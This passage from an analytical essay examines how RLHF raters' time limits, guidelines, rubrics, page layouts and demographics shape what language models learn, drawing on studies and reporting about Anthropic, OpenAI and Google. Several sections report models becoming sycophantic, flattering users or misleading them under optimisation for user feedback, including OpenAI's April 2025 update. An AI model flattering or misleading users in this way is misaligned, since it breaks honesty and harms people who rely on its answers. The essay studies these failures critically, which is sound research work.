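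The conclusion depends on evidence arriving at a steady rate, but a rater notices length and tone almost at once and may take minutes to find a false claim. Suppose that a long, confident answer has an advantage of 1 point of log-odds until the rater finds its one serious error, and a disadvantage of 1 point after that. If raters check the 20 claims from the earlier table in random order, 27% will choose the wrong answer with a 30-minute timer, 48% with 15 minutes, 60% with ten and 73% with three. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a deadline can create a shared bias even when every rater works carefully until time runs out.

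Rushed choices are also a problem for methods that treat speed as a sign of conviction. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to treat faster choices as stronger preferences. It compares response times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same rater, because some people are slower and some tasks are harder. In tests on artificial data, it matched a standard reward model while using 61 to 83% as many labels. However, the researchers simulated the response times by assuming that strong preferences produce fast choices. On a real project, a rater's fastest choices might be the ones she made by comparing only the lengths of the responses. The method would then give the most weight to her least careful work, even if it compared her choices only with each other.

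### Whether hurried raters resemble users

One argument for short timers is that the model's users skim too. A rater who reads quickly reacts more like them than one who studies two answers for half an hour and may reward details that nobody else will notice.

Quick ratings are a reasonable way to judge style. If most people find a layout cluttered or a greeting too chirpy at first glance, the developer needs to know that. Length is a partial exception, because a rater on a timer and a user following repair instructions have different reasons to want a short answer.

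The argument does not hold for factual accuracy. Whether a dose of lisinopril is safe does not depend on the reader's first impression, and users can rely on a quick read only if someone else has checked the answer. Their own reactions are a poor substitute for that check. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites studies in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and judged them less biased. Chandna and colleagues doubt Wen's evidence but accept that optimising for users' feedback has created incentives to mislead people in real products.

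Confidence is partly a matter of style, since some people like blunt answers and others prefer gentle ones. But readers also use a confident tone to judge how far to rely on a claim, and a rater can't tell whether the confidence is justified without checking.

Paid raters and users may also differ most when the stakes are high. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers among Anthropic's raters shrank from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones, while among Chatbot Arena voters it grew from 7.8 to 16.3. The two groups saw different prompts and different models, so the difference may not be due to the people. But if paid raters resist agreeable answers more when the stakes are high, a timer that made them react like users would weaken that resistance.

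## Guidelines, rubrics and who decides what a good answer is

Even with plenty of time, a rater has to know what makes one answer better than another. The developer can tell her in a written guideline or leave her to decide. If she hurries, she may misapply the guideline or, when the decision is hers, misreport her own view.

### Opinions and rules

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims that a guideline can have. Under a descriptive guideline, raters give their own views, as in a survey. Under a prescriptive guideline, they apply one written view whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

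When two raters disagree under a prescriptive guideline, either one of them has misapplied it or the guideline is unclear. Under a descriptive guideline, the disagreement may be what the researcher wants to know about, although it is hard to distinguish from a mistake. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset builders never choose between the two aims, so their labels neither show the range of people's beliefs nor reflect one belief applied consistently.

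To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
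| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The figures imply that people labelling at random, in the same overall proportions, would have agreed on roughly 70% of the posts. Detailed guidelines produced 78% of the possible improvement over that level, compared with 15% for the short definition. People with the short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as people giving their personal feelings, so they were probably relying on their own views.

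This is a warning for RLHF, because "helpful, honest and harmless" is also a short definition. But the experiment doesn't show that equally detailed rules would work as well for preference labels. Rules for deciding whether a tweet is hateful are easier to write than rules for choosing between two long answers on any subject.

Röttger and colleagues estimate that using descriptive labels to represent a population's views on one item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters, and they cite a study that recruited 641 people to label 15 examples. An RLHF project that gets one label per comparison, from whoever its vendor has hired, collects opinions that don't clearly represent any population.

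### The first instructions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's early project was closer to the descriptive kind. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, not define "helpful" or "harmless", so they mostly let the raters decide what both words meant. They thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. They also hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Honesty was an exception. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful.

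The researchers themselves still decided how to balance helpfulness against harm. They collected labels for each separately, so raters did not have to decide how much risk a helpful answer was worth. Reward models fitted to one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, so the balance depended heavily on how the researchers mixed the data. Over the whole project, the data came to about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harm comparisons.

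OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were more prescriptive. Ouyang and colleagues asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, raters were still supposed to favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as therapy, medicine or law.

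Suppose a model gives two accurate answers to a parent who writes, "My 15-year-old has changed the passcode on her phone. How do I get in?" Answer A explains how to reset the phone through the family account. Answer B mentions that this is possible but mostly advises talking to her first, because reading her messages in secret could damage her trust.

| Instruction | How a rater would decide | Label |
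|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness task: choose the more helpful and honest answer | By her own idea of what would help this parent | A or B |
| Anthropic, harm task: choose the more harmful answer | By her own idea of harm | A as the more harmful, if she objects to snooping |
| OpenAI, training labels: helpfulness first | A does what the parent asked | A preferred |
| OpenAI, final evaluation: truthfulness and harmlessness first | B carries less risk, unless the exception applies | Usually B preferred |

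A rater who dislikes snooping but thinks A answers the question could give every label in the table without changing her mind. Even in the last row, she must judge whether A is "much" more helpful and "slightly" more harmful, and whether a family quarrel is high-stakes. OpenAI's instructions are the most detailed of these, but they still rely on her own preference in borderline cases, where OpenAI suggested asking which answer she would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help her.

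Anthropic's lower agreement rate fits the pattern in the hate speech experiment, but it is weak evidence because the two companies' rates are hard to compare. Despite Anthropic's loose instructions, its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did on about 320 comparisons. Pooling the raters' judgments may have cancelled many of their individual differences.

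### Raters' values or the client's

A guideline can't cover every comparison, and someone has to decide the rest. The less the developer writes down, the more often that person is the rater, and each new rule hands some of her decisions to whoever wrote it. Let g be the share of comparisons that the guideline settles, and c the share of those on which raters follow it. Then something other than the rule decides

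1 − g × c

of the labels. If the guideline settles 80% of comparisons and raters follow it 90% of the time, that leaves 28%. If a short task timer stops them from looking rules up, and they follow it only 60% of the time, it leaves 52%. The figures are invented, but Röttger and colleagues do warn that raters need enough time per item to refer back to a long guideline.

For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients from three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They found that clients write their own view of the world into the instructions, and that performance metrics and software design discourage any other reading. Workers who depend on the income have little choice but to comply. In a companion paper with Tianling Yang, they ask why researchers talk about bias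 when they mean power. Correcting workers' prejudices will not help much if the client chose the wrong categories.

Interviews and documents can show how this pressure works, but not how much of the variation in labels it explains. The hate speech experiment provides some quantitative evidence, since changing only the written instructions raised agreement by about 20 points, but it did not compare this with the effect of hiring different people.

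Raters keep some influence even under detailed guidelines. In the experiment, pairs of people given such guidelines still disagreed on about 6% of posts. Röttger and colleagues note that extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They also cite an experiment in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in labels but did not eliminate it. Miceli and Posada's argument is probably strongest for work with fixed categories, such as tagging images. Preference raters have more room for judgment because guideline writers cannot foresee every pair of answers or say how much a small flaw should count.

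Developers usually can't tell which labels came from a rule and which from the rater's own judgment. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters in the usual approaches don't record which guidelines they relied on. The paper proposes that raters report the relevant guidelines with each label, and finds only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required this. For preference data, such a record would show which cases the rules don't cover and whether raters on short timers stop citing the rules that take longest to apply.

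### The layout of the rating page

A developer can change the labels people give without changing the definition of a good answer. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had people label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned them to one of five page designs. One design put everything on a single screen. Two split each tweet's questions about hate speech and offensive language across separate screens, in opposite orders. In the last two, people answered one question for their whole batch of tweets before going through it again for the other.

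*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) reports that the share of labels marking offensive language ranged from 52 to 59% across the designs, and the share marking hate speech from 27 to 34%. The researchers then trained a separate model on the labels from each design. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on tweets with and without the feature, ranged from 77 to 80% for offensive language and from 68 to 70% for hate speech.

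In the two designs where people went through the batch twice, the models were weaker for whichever question came second. Eckman and colleagues suggest an order effect, and tiredness is one possible cause. A 7-point spread in the labels is more than twice the shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assumed when calculating how training can magnify a bias. But giving tweets yes-or-no labels is a different task from rating preferences, so we can't assume that preference ratings would show the same spread.

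Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, varied the format of preference rating. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course. Each person scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same answers in pairs. To convert the individual scores into preferences, the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They deliberately kept the instructions general and did not define "quality".

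| Preferences compared | Same verdict | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both comparing pairs | 59% | 19% |
| Two people, both scoring single answers | 54% | 14% |
| One person, comparing pairs and scoring single answers | 60% | 12% |

In the remaining cases, one verdict was a tie and the other was not. A person's verdicts in the two formats matched about as often as two people's verdicts in the same format. People mostly disagreed about different pairs in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. They found no evidence that comparisons give better data than single scores, though this is a common reason for preferring comparisons.

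No one repeated a task in the same format, so some of the 12% of outright reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The coarse 1-to-5 scale also created ties. But Slovic's review had already found systematic reversals between choosing and scoring, so inconsistency is unlikely to explain everything.

### Google's changing rules

In 2023, Google told the contractors who rated Bard's answers that they didn't need to check facts rigorously. Google had effectively decided in advance how much accuracy should count relative to qualities raters could see at a glance. A rater who missed a wrong dosage might have been following the guideline correctly, and more conscientious raters would not have solved the problem.

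Google also changed what raters had to do with subjects they didn't know, according to *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025), the Guardian's report on GlobalLogic. Contractors working on Gemini could previously skip prompts outside their expertise, including medical ones. An internal guideline of December 2024 required them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest. One rater said he was told to check the accuracy of answers to a question on astrophysics and another on mathematics, though he knew nothing about either subject.

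The change could alter labels a good deal. Say that 30% of the raters who see a medical comparison are qualified to judge it, and that they choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. The rest choose it only 40% of the time, because the other answer is better written. If the unqualified raters skip, the accurate answer wins by 90 to 10. If they all rate, its share is

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.55

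and its lead in a reward model's scores falls from 2.20 to 0.20. A developer that reads the notes could set these ratings aside or use them only to judge clarity, on which a lay reader's opinion is useful. A bare preference label doesn't include the note.

Google's rules for raters on offensive material loosened in 2025. Bansal reports that in April GlobalLogic gave raters a document with a new rule: hate speech, harassment, sexual material or lies did not count as a safety violation if the model only repeated what the user had supplied. The rater Rachael Sawyer said the model had previously not been allowed to use racial slurs at all, but from February could repeat a slur from the user's prompt.

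Google told the Guardian that its policies on hate speech had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added a clause to its published policy on generative AI that allowed exceptions where substantial public benefits, for example in art or education, outweighed the harm. There is a reasonable argument for the distinction, since a model that translates or analyses a hateful message may have to repeat it. But Google made this decision, and raters who disagreed had to apply it anyway. If a developer pooled ratings from before and after such a change, the ratings would contradict each other even though every rater had followed the rules.

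Another GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, but she said in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing the rating. Röttger and colleagues' reasoning implies that the company should respond to such a disagreement by checking whether its guideline is unclear. Forced consensus hides the problem and raises the agreement rate. Forced consensus also complicates Miceli and Posada's account, because another rater held the power in that meeting.

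If Google is right that the ratings do not directly affect its models, these rules mainly changed how it measured Gemini.

### Scoring sycophancy at OpenAI

Contractors on Project Lily, the OpenAI project in the leaked documents, score answers from 1 to 7. According to Cox, one guide describes an excellent answer as one that understands what the user wants, helps accurately, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to later coverage of Cox's report, OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to use fewer emojis, avoid "AI-speak" and sound more restrained and professional. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes contractors scoring whether replies are too sycophantic or treat the chatbot as human.

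OpenAI has a good reason not to let people's tastes decide how sycophantic its models should be. In April 2025 it released a ChatGPT update that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later said that such feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Chatbot Arena voters showed a similar preference for unwarranted agreement, and a survey of raters who share that preference would reproduce it. A rule against flattery can work against a bias that raters share, provided they recognise flattery.

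Raters may not all recognise sycophancy in the same places. Suppose a user who has just lost a job asks whether quitting the previous one was a mistake. One rater might see a kind reply as appropriately warm, and another as sycophantic. The guide leaves raters to decide where warmth becomes sycophancy, and one contractor told Cox that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other. OpenAI's replies to Cox dealt with users' privacy and don't show how consistently contractors apply the sycophancy rule or how much their scores have changed ChatGPT.

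### Expert-written rubrics

Some developers now want experts to set separate criteria for each prompt. 凤凰网 traces the change to industry worries that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever but weren't reliable enough for real work. On one Mercor project, several hundred people worked on tasks that each took hours. For each task, they wrote a question that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

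A common way to score an answer with a rubric is to add up the points for the criteria the answer meets. Suppose a financial planner writes the following rubric for answers to a user who asks whether to invest spare money or pay off a student loan early.

| Criterion | Points | Confident answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the loan's interest rate with likely returns | 4 | 4 | 4 |
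| Recommends one option | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains that returns are not guaranteed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Asks about emergency savings | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 8 |

The cautious answer wins by a point. If the planner had left out emergency savings, the confident answer would have won by 7 to 6. If she had kept that criterion but given 5 points for a clear recommendation, the confident answer would have won by 9 to 8. Graders could agree on every line under all three rubrics, which would show that they had read the answers carefully, but the planner's choice of criteria and points would still decide which answer won.

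A rubric can reduce the effect of a grader's haste and habits, but it gives its author more influence. In ordinary comparisons, one rater's unusual taste affects a single label among many, while a rubric author's taste affects every answer scored against the rubric, whether by a person or a model. Over thousands of prompts and authors, individual tastes should largely cancel out, but habits shared across a profession won't. If most doctors include a point for advising the patient to make an appointment, a model trained on their rubrics will learn to give that advice, even when the patient would prefer a straight answer.

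The client also influences rubrics by choosing which professions to hire and which rubrics to accept, so an author who wants more work has a reason to write the kind it accepts. Expertise doesn't settle every scoring decision either. A cardiologist knows which symptoms are urgent, but she can't work out from her training how many points reassurance should be worth relative to a blunt account of the risks. A developer could measure the author's influence by having two experts write rubrics for the same prompts and counting how often the rubrics favour different answers.

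Rubrics at least put these choices in writing. Röttger and colleagues count this as an advantage of prescriptive guidelines, since outsiders can read the rules and challenge them. But the confidentiality agreements that keep clients' names from raters also make the rules hard for outsiders to see. The public learned what OpenAI asks of Project Lily's contractors because someone leaked the instructions.

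## Who the raters are and whose judgments the model learns

When the instructions leave a choice open, a rater uses her own judgment, and someone from another country or generation, or with different political views, might choose differently. Who gets hired can therefore affect what a model learns, even when every rater has enough time and fair pay.

### What developers have disclosed

Most of the public information about raters comes from small voluntary surveys of workers on early projects. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the InstructGPT raters, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes Anthropic's early crowdworkers. These crowdworkers were a red team, which means they tried to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic used their conversations to train its reward model for harmlessness.

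| | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Anthropic, red team |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 19 of about 40 | 115 of 324 |
| Country | 4 Filipino, 4 Bangladeshi, 3 American, 7 of other nationalities | All based in the United States |
| Ethnicity | 10 Southeast Asian, 6 white, 3 Latino, 2 Black, 1 East Asian | 94 white, 10 Black, 3 Asian, 1 Hispanic, a few others |
| Age | 14 under 35, none 65 or over | 29 under 35, 2 aged 65 or over |
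| Education | 17 with a degree | 74 with a degree |
| Politics | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI published percentages, and the counts in the table are the only ones that fit them. With so few respondents, each person accounts for more than 5 percentage points. Lodoen and Orchard nevertheless generalize the results to the whole company, writing that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals make up 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers. The survey covered one project, and eight of the 18 people who gave a nationality were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

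Other early papers made similar disclosures. Among the 21 raters who answered a survey for Stiennon and colleagues, the most common ethnicity was white and the most common nationality was American. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers. *STAR* (2024), a later red-teaming study, recruited only US residents, but the group was more varied: 55% white, 24% Black and 13% Hispanic.

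All these surveys count each worker once, but a reward model learns more from workers who supply more labels. About 20 workers supplied most of Anthropic's early data, averaging about 4% each, and the others' opinions had little influence. About 50 of the red team's 324 members produced 80% of its attacks. Because the survey was anonymous, Anthropic couldn't check whether those 50 resembled the rest.

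Comparable figures for the models of 2026 are hard to find. Vendors advertise their contractors' degrees and professions, which are a poor guide to age or politics. One proposed remedy is to count users as raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that the people giving OpenAI feedback became far more diverse once ChatGPT's users in 193 countries could do so. But 193 is the number of countries where users can give feedback, and those who do may be unusual in any of them.

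### How hiring selects for opinions

Wages, language, credentials and screening tests all narrow the group, mostly without anyone intending to select for values.

Who finds the work worth doing depends on the wage. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 US data workers, who earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. A union helped run the survey, and its involvement may have attracted people with complaints. Still, *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) describes earlier research with a similar pattern, in which American crowdworkers were slightly younger and better educated than the population but had lower incomes. Rates differ greatly by country and profession, so a vendor that offers $7.50 for one task and $180 for another hires from very different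 parts of society.

Language and education narrow the pool of raters further. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and nearly all the raters who answered the survey had degrees. A Bangladeshi graduate who judges English prose for a foreign company is not a typical Bangladeshi, so a list of nationalities overstates how much the raters' ways of life vary.

Anthropic tried the general and international workers on Mechanical Turk but judged their work considerably worse. Bai and colleagues based this judgment on spot checks and did not study the question systematically. Anthropic then invited only US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification. It chose its raters for their writing, so a rater who judged carefully but wrote plainly would have been less likely to stay.

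OpenAI wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria. So it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. It also tested how often they agreed with the researchers.

Testing how often candidates agree with the researchers can screen out people with different opinions as well as careless ones. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other half are just as careful but have different taste and agree on 65%. If passing requires 75% agreement on 40 comparisons, about 84% of the first group and 12% of the second will pass. The first group, half of the candidates, then makes up about 87% of the workforce.

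The effect at OpenAI was probably much smaller than this. Its cutoff was soft, and raters who had skipped the test judged InstructGPT similarly. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those by the group left out. What a model learns from some raters evidently applies fairly well to others, but all five groups had come through the same hiring process.

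### What happens to a minority of 30%

Imagine that a user asks whether a newly married couple should have a joint bank account. One answer recommends it and the other recommends separate accounts. If 70% of labels favour the joint account, the gap in the reward model's scores is the logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85. Under ideal training,

odds after training = odds before training × (majority share / minority share)^(1/β)

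where β is the price of drift, as before. With equal starting odds and a β of 0.1, the trained model recommends the joint account by (7/3)^10 to 1, or nearly 4,800 to 1. The table shows how often it would still give the minority's answer.

| Split in the labels | Minority answer, β = 1 | Minority answer, β = 0.1 | Minority answer, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| 55–45 | 45% | 12% | 2% |
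| 60–40 | 40% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 70–30 | 30% | 0.02% | about 1 in 23 million |

The model reproduces the division among the raters only at a β of 1, and only if it starts with equal odds. If the starting model recommended separate accounts nine times in ten, training at a β of 1 would leave it recommending them 79% of the time, even though most raters disagree. At a β of 0.1, the same model would favour the majority's answer by more than 500 to 1. A weak drift penalty therefore magnifies the raters' majority, while a strong one keeps the model close to its starting odds.

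Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model practically ignores the minority. Their central point is that better labels would not prevent this, because the distortion remains even if the reward model represents everybody's preferences perfectly.

They propose a different penalty that rewards the model for spreading its answers in proportion to the scores. On Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, this reduced their measure of mismatch between the model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 at a β of 1. The average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. The measure depends on how likely the model is to produce one exact text rather than another, and the probability of any exact text falls steeply with length, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement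 concerns opinions. They also compared the model with a reward model, not with people.

Giving everyone the majority's answer is sometimes reasonable. If a user wants one layout for a table, the layout that 70% of people prefer is the best guess. Giving the majority's answer is more of a problem when the user wants to know what people think. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

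### Hidden context

A 70–30 split doesn't show who disagreed or why. Thirty raters in a hundred may firmly favour separate accounts, or all hundred may be undecided and choose them 30% of the time. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity and her mood on a given day. Her pay and her task timer also fit the definition.

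They imagine an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 users in 100 find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point of benefit each, while the other 20 gain 50 points each because they learn how they could afford to study. Including the information benefits users by 9.2 points on average. But the labels favour leaving it out by 80 to 20, and so does a reward model trained on them, because each comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how much it mattered to her.

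Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, no matter how many a developer collects. They also prove that reward models fitted in the usual way rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

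The rule does not always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose raters compare a blunt, a gentle and an evasive comment on a user's short story. Sixty percent prefer blunt to gentle and gentle to evasive. The other 40% prefer gentle to evasive and evasive to blunt. Blunt gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, so its average share of the vote is 60%. Gentle gets 40% against blunt and 100% against evasive, so its average is 70%, the highest of the three.

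Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the sixty pretended to prefer the evasive answer to the gentle one, the gentle answer's average would fall to 40% and the blunt answer would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF. The incentive must be slight for most paid raters, since they don't know which model they are training or how others will vote. A bonus for agreement gives them a more immediate reason to misreport.

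The proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, wider where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's data, mixing the helpfulness and harm labels without marking which were which. In one version, the text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harm alone. The method therefore detected that information was missing from the mixed data.

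They then scored answers by the pessimistic end of the range. An ordinary reward model had preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. The best version of the new model did so on 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The hidden context here was a difference between two sets of instructions, and differences between people may be harder to detect. Pessimistic scoring would also penalize an answer that most people dislike, even if a minority badly needs it.

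### Does background change ratings?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from ratings of offensive language. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts, and a smaller group rate several hundred. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Raters' opinions and politics therefore mattered, and a survey of only their age and education would miss them. The raters judged short posts, though, and did not compare a chatbot's answers.

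DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, and more than 100 Americans judged each of another 350. Because so many people rated each of these conversations, researchers can compare how different groups judged the same material. In *Annotation Alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used the 350 conversations to test how well GPT-4's safety ratings matched those of ten groups defined by race and gender. Ratings varied a great deal within groups, and even this dataset was too small to establish whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others.

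PRISM, the dataset with the repeated greetings, covers many more countries and includes samples meant to represent the British and American populations. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for up to six conversations, some on any subject and others about values or controversial issues. The models' ranking depended on whom they sampled. But different groups also raised different subjects, so a model might rank lower among older people either because they dislike its answers or because they ask it harder questions.

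In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) argue against relying on group averages. The title refers to the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from her group's average. The researchers trained a network to predict how each person would rate toxic comments. Adding components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions. In 2025, Orlikowski and other colleagues trained language models on five rating tasks and gave them the raters' demographic details. The predictions improved, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular individuals.

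These results are compatible with those of Sap and colleagues. Suppose that 60% of one group and 50% of another prefer a cautious answer to a confident one. If the groups are equally large, knowing which group a rater belongs to explains only about 1% of the variation in choices. But a developer that hired only from the first group would get a 60–40 split, and at a β of 0.1 its trained model would give the cautious answer 98% of the time. Hiring only from the second group would produce a tie. A trait that barely helps predict individual choices can still matter for training, because averaging over many labels removes individual differences but not a difference between groups.

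The 10-point difference is invented. Real ones vary with the question, and guidelines that override raters' own views should make them smaller.

### Looking for raters in the model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared nine language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The answers of models without feedback training were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Answers from OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. The newest of these models often put more than 99% of its probability on one opinion, as the majority calculation would predict.

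Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the change fitted the InstructGPT survey, in which most raters were young graduates. The fit is weak, because only three of the respondents were American, nobody reported their politics, and a graduate in Manila may not share the opinions of a liberal graduate in Boston. The models are also several generations old.

More recent measurements still find a political tilt. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans generally thought the answers leaned left, Republicans more strongly. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, so an instruction can change how slanted a model seems without new ratings.

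A bias in a finished model could come from its pretraining text, the example answers people wrote for it, the guidelines, the raters, or later safety training. For instance, OpenAI told raters evaluating InstructGPT that "the president" need not mean the American one. If a model stopped assuming that its users were American, the cause could be that instruction, or that most of the surveyed raters weren't American.

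Two experiments point to causes other than raters' opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The resulting models favoured left-leaning political statements, although nobody had rated political statements for the training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten public reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to personal agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to warmth towards others. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preference labels.

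To isolate the raters' influence, an experimenter has to keep the starting model and the task the same and change only the people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained separate models on the preferences of different social groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups behaved differently. This is direct evidence that a model can learn a particular group's judgments. But developers normally mix their raters together, so the experiment can't show how much of any commercial model's values came from its workforce.

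### "Delve"

The best-known attempt to trace a model's habits to its raters concerns the word "delve". By early 2024, readers had noticed that ChatGPT used it far more often than most people do, and it was spreading through scientific abstracts. That April, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* that the model might have picked up the word from its raters. He wrote that "delve" is more common in the business English of Nigeria and that AI companies hire many workers in Africa to give feedback.

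In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscore", whose sudden rise in scientific abstracts probably came from language models. They tested possible causes and found no evidence that the models' architecture, training algorithm or training text was responsible. When they compared versions of Llama with and without feedback training, the results were consistent with feedback playing a part. But when they showed people texts with and without such words, the participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. The word was notorious by then, which may have put them off.

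*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) imitated the rating process more closely and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text containing certain overused words. Together the two papers make it fairly likely that human feedback encourages this vocabulary, but they do not show that African raters were the source.

African raters' preferences could explain the model's use of "delve" only if OpenAI used many African raters on the relevant data and those raters favoured the word more than others did. The first point is uncertain. The InstructGPT survey includes one Zimbabwean and nobody from Nigeria or Kenya, but it covers only part of one team, before ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had labelled abusive text for OpenAI, but their labels were for a filter that detects such text, not for comparing answers. The word's frequency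 in Nigerian business writing doesn't establish the second point, since people don't always prefer to read the words they use. Contractors also wrote example answers for InstructGPT, so the model could have learned the word by imitating those answers, even if no rater preferred it.

It is also risky to infer raters' nationality from a model's vocabulary, because RLHF can amplify slight preferences. Ouyang and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to 0.02. With that setting, a preference of 51 to 49 for the version of a sentence containing "delve" would, under ideal training, multiply its odds more than sevenfold. A slight liking for formal words would be enough to produce this effect, and raters in Manila or Ohio could have it as easily as raters in Lagos. Researchers could test this directly by giving raters in several countries the same pairs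 of sentences, differing only in that word, with the same pay and time limit. OpenAI could also count how its own raters in each country had chosen.

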